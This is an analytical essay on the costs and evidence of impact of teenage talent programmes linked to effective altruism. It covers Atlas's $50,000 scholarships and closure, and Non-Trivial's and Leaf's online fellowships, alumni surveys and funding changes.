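Scholarships were no longer the main expense in 2023, though the critic and most of those who replied concentrated on them. Atlas cut the main award by 80%, but its spending per attending student fell by only a third. Even excluding grants, Atlas spent about nine times as much per student as Open Philanthropy had paid per place at ESPR in 2017. Premises cost $1.13 million, of which Atlas recovered about a third in rent. In 2024 it ran no camps but still spent $604,000 on premises, offices and computing. Its expenses over the three years come to about $69,000 for each student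 who attended a camp.

### The argument over $50,000

The critic guessed that $25,000 would have attracted 80–90% of the same applicants, and that an unconditional $5,000 would have attracted just as many good applicants. Defenders asked for evidence, and the critic had little beyond the experience of other programmes. One defender said that similar schemes pay comparable sums, but would have chosen between $10,000 and $30,000. Another mentioned the Thiel Fellowship, which gives promising young people $100,000. A sceptic answered that the Thiel Fellowship had a much longer record and better publicity, and that Atlas was unlikely to attract applicants of the same calibre in its first year.

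In 2023 Atlas offered $10,000, a fifth of the earlier amount, and still found 99 fellows and 134 finalists. The smaller scholarship was enough to fill the places, though not necessarily with equally strong students, and by then Atlas also had a year of word of mouth. SPARC and ESPR attract olympiad medallists without offering scholarships. The money did appeal to some applicants. One of the Perse pupils, who was considering American universities, gave the scholarship and the trip to California as reasons for applying.

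Friends among the fellows had told the critic that many of them had parents who could pay for university. A fellow replied with the results of a poll in which Vollmer had asked who would benefit from a full scholarship. Of the 50 to 60 who answered, seven said their parents were already paying for everything, nine said they already had a full scholarship, and 36 said one would help their careers or reduce their loans. The fellow who replied had a place at Cambridge and might have to turn it down because of the cost.

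If the answers are taken at face value, at least 60% of respondents had a use for more money, but the poll may overstate how many fellows needed it. About half of the fellows did not respond, and those who were short of money were probably more likely to respond. Anyone who suspected that the poll might lead to a full scholarship also had a reason to say yes. The question was about benefit rather than need, and many students who could afford university would benefit from having someone else pay for it.

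Some replies defended the scholarship as a way to give fellows time, regardless of financial need. A second fellow could afford university without help, but was considering a year of possibly unpaid work abroad, which their parents were unlikely to fund. A researcher remembered losing time to dull software jobs and maths tutoring while trying to do early research. Others objected that EA funders already supported promising young people with good projects. The answer was that those grants came slowly and required a definite plan, which a beginner may not have.

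This seems to me the best argument for giving money to students from comfortable families. But in the first year, one fellow reported that most had hardly used their scholarships, partly because the money did not expire. At the end of 2024, Atlas still owed $1.64 million, nearly a quarter of all the money it had awarded.

The critic also doubted that Atlas was finding anyone new. Atlas described its work as talent search, yet it looked for many of its fellows in olympiad communities, where SPARC and ESPR had recruited for years. The four Perse pupils fit this pattern, as they all heard of Atlas from teachers at their private school, one of them after taking part in the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Atlas did encourage applicants from less conventional backgrounds, and its 2022 fellows came from 18 countries. Some commenters saw no problem, since they took "talent search" to mean finding the best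 people anywhere. A much cheaper camp could also teach olympiad medallists about AI risk, which they may never have thought about.

Atlas's defenders mostly argued that a few exceptional careers could justify the programme's whole cost. One suggested that the founders and funders might expect more than $500 million of impact, and asked people to wait a few years before judging. Another argued that if a small number of people do most of the good, attracting one student with the very highest potential can be worth an extra $45,000, even compared with ten students who are only slightly less promising. The former junior counsellor applied this to AI safety, arguing that even a few recruits would matter because fewer than 500 people were working full-time on alignment, and that perhaps 60 fellows planned to study computer science, mathematics or something close to them.

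If five of the 2022 students became alignment researchers who would otherwise have done something else, each would have cost about $1.6 million. Whether that is good value depends on how much one more researcher is worth. The critic compared Atlas with the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, and estimated that giving the foundation $50,000 would save over ten lives. At that rate, Atlas's spending for 2022 would have saved more than 1,600 lives.

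Even if a few careers account for most of the impact, a $50,000 award is justified only if it changes who applies or what they go on to do. Raising the scholarship from $10,000 to $50,000 costs $4 million for every 100 fellows, which would pay for about 940 places at ESPR at its 2017 price.

Atlas's early results came from anonymous surveys, which more than 80% of fellows answered. They gave the programme 9 out of 10, both immediately afterwards and several months later. The typical fellow reported using techniques such as noticing confusion or adjusting a probability about once a week, up from once a month. The organisers' impression was that the experience had been fairly transformative for about 30% of fellows, which would be some 33 people at a cost of about $240,000 each.

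### Why Atlas closed

In November 2023 Vollmer announced that Atlas would run no more programmes. He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but funders were no longer likely to support that. At 2023 costs, taking 300 students a year would have required about $15 million annually, considerably more than Open Philanthropy had given Atlas in total.

Vollmer also wrote that the programme had helped exceptional young people pursue ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". He gave no figures. It was too early to judge the fellows' careers, since the first of them had attended only the summer before last. The former junior counsellor had expected a fair assessment to take five to ten years.

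The remaining reason was the speed of progress in AI. Vollmer and other staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves than by looking for teenagers who might work on it later.

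## Non-Trivial: an online research programme and the evidence on its alumni

Non-Trivial works entirely online, so it pays for no venue or flights and can take several hundred students a year. Its founder, Peter McIntyre, had set up the advising service and job board at 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy funded early work on a project "aimed at introducing high school students to EA", and *Announcing Non-Trivial* (2022) described the result as an EA learning platform for teenagers. The first fellowship followed in 2023. Non-Trivial now shares a director and a legal entity with Leaf, which runs five-week online courses for teenagers, and the two publish much of their data together.

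### From puzzles to a finished project

Applicants, who are usually between 14 and 20, start with puzzles. *Summer program for high schoolers* (2024) mentions sections on probability, brainteasers and game theory. An earlier version also tested synonyms and analogies. A commenter on McIntyre's *Non-Trivial Fellowship* (2023) complained that the synonyms and analogies were much easier for native English speakers, and that the whole test was essentially an IQ test. The site also showed applicants their scores, which the commenter thought would encourage some to game the test and leave others feeling inadequate.

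Successful applicants join the four-week Research Foundations Program. According to Borderless' *Research Foundations Program*, they complete weekly worksheets, hold discussions on Discord, compare global problems and draft a career plan. Non-Trivial then picks its fellows from this group.

The fellowship runs for eight weeks in the summer. According to Borderless' *Research Fellows Program*, fellows choose a project, study the problem in depth, refine their idea, build a proof of concept and improve it until they present it at a Demo Day. They work alone or in teams, and each has a facilitator as a mentor. Jonah Boucher, who now leads both organisations, used *Meet the next generation of high impact leaders and researchers* (2026) to invite outside experts to help score the projects and choose the winners of several $10,000 scholarships.

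Non-Trivial had 3,823 applicants in 2026. It accepted 532 of them for the first stage, and 417 finished it. It then accepted 137 fellows from 26 countries, and 125 of them completed a project, about one for every 30 applicants.

Non-Trivial used to receive far more applications. EA Forum's *Non-Trivial* gives a figure of over 25,000 for the first year of fellowships. Every fellow received $500 that year, whereas project grants in 2026 came to $21,000 in total, or about $170 per fellow. Less money may have put some applicants off, but the standard of accepted students has not fallen. Their median puzzle score in 2026 was just below the 99.9th percentile for adults, higher than in any earlier cohort.

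One team from 2023 wrote a policy proposal on information security at leading AI companies, aiming to make it harder to break in and steal or destroy a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time. The team also compiled a list of promising security practices. It won $17,000, with first prize both overall and in a category for AI governance.

It is unclear how many fellows choose AI. The EA Forum page lists six fellows' projects from 2023 and early 2024, and at least three are about AI safety, but the forum's readers are unusually interested in that subject. None of the seven examples in McIntyre's *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial* is about AI. They include a forecasting model for dengue and a way to diagnose Alzheimer's from how people walk.

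### What a place costs

Non-Trivial puts the cost of running both stages in 2026 at about $300,000, or roughly $720 for each person who finished the first stage. If the first stage serves only to find fellows, the cost is better measured as $2,400 for each of the 125 completed fellowships. The fairest figure is somewhere in between, since the roughly 280 people who finished the first stage without becoming fellows presumably gained something too.

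In December 2024, McIntyre asked for about $360,000 to admit another 100 fellows, which implies a higher cost of $3,600 each. But the same post compares a minimal year of 500 first-stage places and 50 fellows with a baseline year of 800 places and 150 fellows, so the money would probably have paid for 300 more first-stage places as well.

| What is counted | Cost |
|---|---|
| Both 2026 stages, per first-stage completion | $720 |
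| Both 2026 stages, per completed fellowship | $2,400 |
| The same, with all grants and prizes added | $2,960 |
| 2024 request, per additional fellow | $3,600 |
| 2024 request, per additional first-stage place | $1,200 |

The table has a third row because Non-Trivial does not make clear whether the $300,000 includes the project grants, $42,000 in scholarships and $7,000 in special prizes. Overheads are a bigger uncertainty. Leaf's published costs cover only its direct spending on each cohort, and Non-Trivial's may do the same. In July 2025 Non-Trivial advertised for a chief executive at £75,000 to £95,000, at least a third of $300,000. McIntyre had wanted about $1 million for core operations in 2026, which would have come to $8,000 for each completed fellowship.

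The lower figures are well below the price of a place at ESPR in 2017, and $8,000 is nearly twice that price. All of them are far less than Atlas spent per student.

### Measuring impact from alumni

McIntyre's 2024 review reports a survey of 176 past fellows and 278 finalists, who had taken a forerunner of the first stage. Of these 454 people, 164 replied (36%). Such a low response rate leaves the results very uncertain. For example, if half of those who replied had credited Non-Trivial with changing their career plans, the true share of the whole group could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the others would have agreed, to 82%, if all of them would have. Alumni with good news are probably more likely to reply, so the lower half of that range is more plausible.

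The review gives no such share. It mentions alumni who co-wrote a report for the UN or published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and says more examples are available on request. Most of its statistics are about ability. Fellows averaged 1560 on the SAT, the American university admissions test, compared with 1550 for Harvard students. Of the 85 fellows who reported a university place, about 57% were going to an Ivy League university or one of the world's top ten.

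These numbers describe the students Non-Trivial selected. Students who do extremely well on its puzzles will tend to do well on the SAT and get into a famous university even without eight weeks of online research. Among the 2024 participants, 16 of the 37 fellows with a university place were going to a top university, compared with four of the 20 finalists. But the finalists also had lower SAT scores, so the fellowship shouldn't be credited with that gap.

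By 2026 Non-Trivial and Leaf had mapped the paths of more than 500 recent alumni. At least 40 were staff, organisers or fellows at an EA or AI safety organisation. That is about 8% of those mapped, but the programmes do not explain how they chose whom to map. Leaf alone had more than 3,000 course alumni on its mailing list in 2025, according to *What Leaf learned about cost-effective talent development*. If the programmes mostly mapped alumni who had stayed in touch, the share among everyone who took part could be closer to 1%.

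Since the two organisations pool their alumni, outsiders can't tell how many of the 40 attended Non-Trivial or how many work on AI. The 40 include people at Redwood Research, which does technical AI safety work, and at PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, but also people at biosecurity organisations and student EA groups.

Even a complete count would not show how many fellows entered the field because of the programme. Suppose 8% of Non-Trivial's fellows entered the field. At $2,400 per fellowship, that would be $30,000 per entrant. If three quarters of them would have entered anyway, the cost per additional person would be $120,000. If 19 out of 20 would have, it would be $600,000. The published data are not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

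Sam Smith, who runs Leaf's courses, reported in *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* that half of the students accepted had not come across EA, 80,000 Hours, Non-Trivial or the blog Astral Codex Ten in the previous three months. Only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on sources like these. This is encouraging because these students were less likely to be heading for AI safety work already, though many would have met the ideas at university. Smith also called 20 students whom Leaf referred to Non-Trivial "counterfactual finds" because they had not applied there themselves. They may well have reached Non-Trivial only through Leaf, but that is not yet evidence about their careers.

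Personal accounts give more direct evidence. One winner, from the team that wrote the information security proposal, had been interested in cybersecurity and finance before the fellowship and planned to work on AI safety afterwards. The winner also reported being more confident and was still working on AI information security. Funders hope for this kind of change, and participants know what they were planning before the fellowship. But the winner was still at school and wrote the account to encourage people to apply for jobs at Non-Trivial. Somebody who already liked cybersecurity might also have become interested in protecting AI models without a fellowship.

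McIntyre's review also quotes the programme's lead grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who said that "our estimates suggest they meet OP's cost-effectiveness bar for this kind of outreach". This deserves some weight because the grantmaker had probably seen more data than Non-Trivial published, and was praising a programme that Open Philanthropy's main donor had decided to stop funding. But Open Philanthropy had backed Non-Trivial since 2022, so the grantmaker was not a neutral judge, and the review gives neither the estimates nor the bar.

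### Leaf's test with a comparison group

Leaf, which began in 2021 with residential courses in Britain, has tried a better method. In *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (2024), Jamie Harris, then Leaf's managing director, described an experiment on the 2023 Changemakers Fellowship, a residential programme with 755 applicants. Three months after the programme, Harris and Michael Noetel compared accepted applicants with those who had narrowly missed a place, adjusting for differences between the two groups.

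Harris found some positive changes, but disappointingly few given the expense. Harris estimated that the programme was about a third as cost-effective as the previous year's residential course, and Leaf stopped prioritising residential programmes.

Leaf turned to online courses, which were much cheaper. Its most recent cohort at the time had cost about £250 for each student who finished at the highest level. Harris judged these courses mainly by what participants reported. Participants on a history course in late 2023 reported changing their university and career plans about as often as the Changemakers fellows had. Harris found this promising for the price.

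This rate of reported change is less promising than it looks, because Changemakers had a similar rate but poor results when measured against a comparison group. Many 17-year-olds change their plans over any three-month period, and an organiser who asks only participants will credit the programme with all of those changes. The same caution applies to Leaf's report that most of its fellows in early 2024 had changed their career plans.

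The camps have too few students for a larger test, but Non-Trivial turned away about 3,300 applicants in 2026. It could draw lots among several hundred applicants near the cut-off, then follow both those admitted and those rejected into their careers. Getting replies would be harder, since most past participants did not answer the 2024 survey and rejected applicants have even less reason to. Searching public profiles in the same way for both groups would help. Leaf said in 2025 that it planned to track alumni's choices of university, career and cause, but did not mention a comparison group.

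### Intellectual autonomy

McIntyre's 2024 review also describes an internal review of intellectual autonomy, Non-Trivial's term for participants forming their own views about the ideas they meet. The internal review focused on ideas associated with EA, which was sensible because the programme had started as an introduction to EA. When Non-Trivial launched, one high school student praised it in the comments for "subtly teaching EA principles to my age group", but people who object to recruiting minors worry about that subtlety.

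Non-Trivial rewrote its worksheets and curriculum, added more criticism of EA, and held events and Discord discussions about that criticism. It also made its prize criteria neutral between causes, so that a project on Alzheimer's disease could compete on equal terms with one on AI. The change to the prize criteria was probably the most important, because a teenager can ignore a worksheet's opinions much more easily than thousands of dollars that depend on the choice of topic.

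Some of the prize money is again tied to particular causes. The special prizes in 2026 came from eight outside organisations, each with its own topic. They included two animal charities and four groups that work on AI risk, among them METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. These prizes were worth $7,000 in total, a sixth as much as the main scholarships, so they draw participants towards those causes less strongly than a biased main prize would.

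In 2026, participants who finished the first stage rated their overall satisfaction at 8.4 out of 10, and fellows rated their likelihood of recommending the fellowship at 9.2. Non-Trivial received no reports of harm related to content, ideology or interactions between people, either on its feedback forms or through an anonymous form. This is good evidence that serious distress was rare among those who stayed, but weaker evidence about the 115 people who were accepted and did not finish, some of whom may have left because they disliked the programme.

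Neither measure can establish whether participants think for themselves, because someone whom a programme has persuaded too easily will usually be pleased with it and report no harm. In Leaf's winter 2026 cohort, 82.5% of students said that their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted. Leaf counts this as impact, but the shift could come from careful thought or from spending five weeks with people who agree with one another.

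It would help to know which way students' views moved. If they arrived with varied opinions and left with nearly the same ranking of problems, that would be concerning even if they all rated the course ten out of ten. Non-Trivial could also ask participants to explain the best objections to the view they now hold. For 2025 it chose a simpler measure, agreement with the statement "I felt empowered to choose the problem I research". That is worth asking, though a programme can easily make participants feel they had a choice.

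### Good Ventures leaves and Carina Initiatives steps in

Open Philanthropy gave Non-Trivial about $2.6 million between July 2022 and October 2023 through *Non-Trivial — Fellowship Program* (2023) and two related grants. In June 2024, Open Philanthropy's main donor, Good Ventures, announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. It did not name the areas, but McIntyre's review attributes Non-Trivial's funding gap to "Good Ventures' exit from high school programs".

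The foundation said it made the decision because it had expanded so fast that its leaders were stretched too thin, and it wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they felt more committed to. It also said that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it. In the public discussion that followed, Dustin Moskovitz added that grants also took energy and political influence and caused stress, and that people were wrong to reduce all this to a fear of bad publicity. These were general remarks, and nobody at Good Ventures seems to have explained publicly why high school programmes were on the list. The objections to recruiting minors may have played a part, but there is no direct evidence of this.

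McIntyre called the gap unexpected. Non-Trivial had enough money for most of 2025, but needed the $360,000 to keep admitting as many fellows as in 2024, and about $1 million for the following year. The departing funder provided some of the money. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* (2025) records a grant of $916,374 over two years, or about $458,000 a year, awarded in April 2025.

Carina Initiatives then became the main long-term funder. It was already supporting Leaf, which had become a US nonprofit in 2025. Non-Trivial moved under Leaf's legal entity in 2026. The two still run separate programmes, but Boucher leads both full-time, with McIntyre and Harris as advisers. Leaf charges parents on a sliding scale and gives a free place to the roughly 40% who ask for one. Fees from its two 2026 cohorts came to $104,000, about $29,000 more than the cohorts' direct costs. The organisations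 have secured several years of funding and plan to take 1,600 students in their main programmes over the next year, about twice as many as before.

The new funder, Carina Initiatives, wants to build a better system for developing mathematical talent in the United States, and describes its mission in terms of science and technology rather than catastrophic risk. Impala's *Carina Initiatives Inc* reports that Carina gave $9.1 million to 31 organisations in 2024. A fellow who becomes a pure mathematician presumably serves Carina's purpose as well as one who goes into alignment research. That should make it easier for Non-Trivial to let participants reach their own conclusions, although Non-Trivial and Leaf still list jobs and fellowships at EA and AI safety organisations among their main results.
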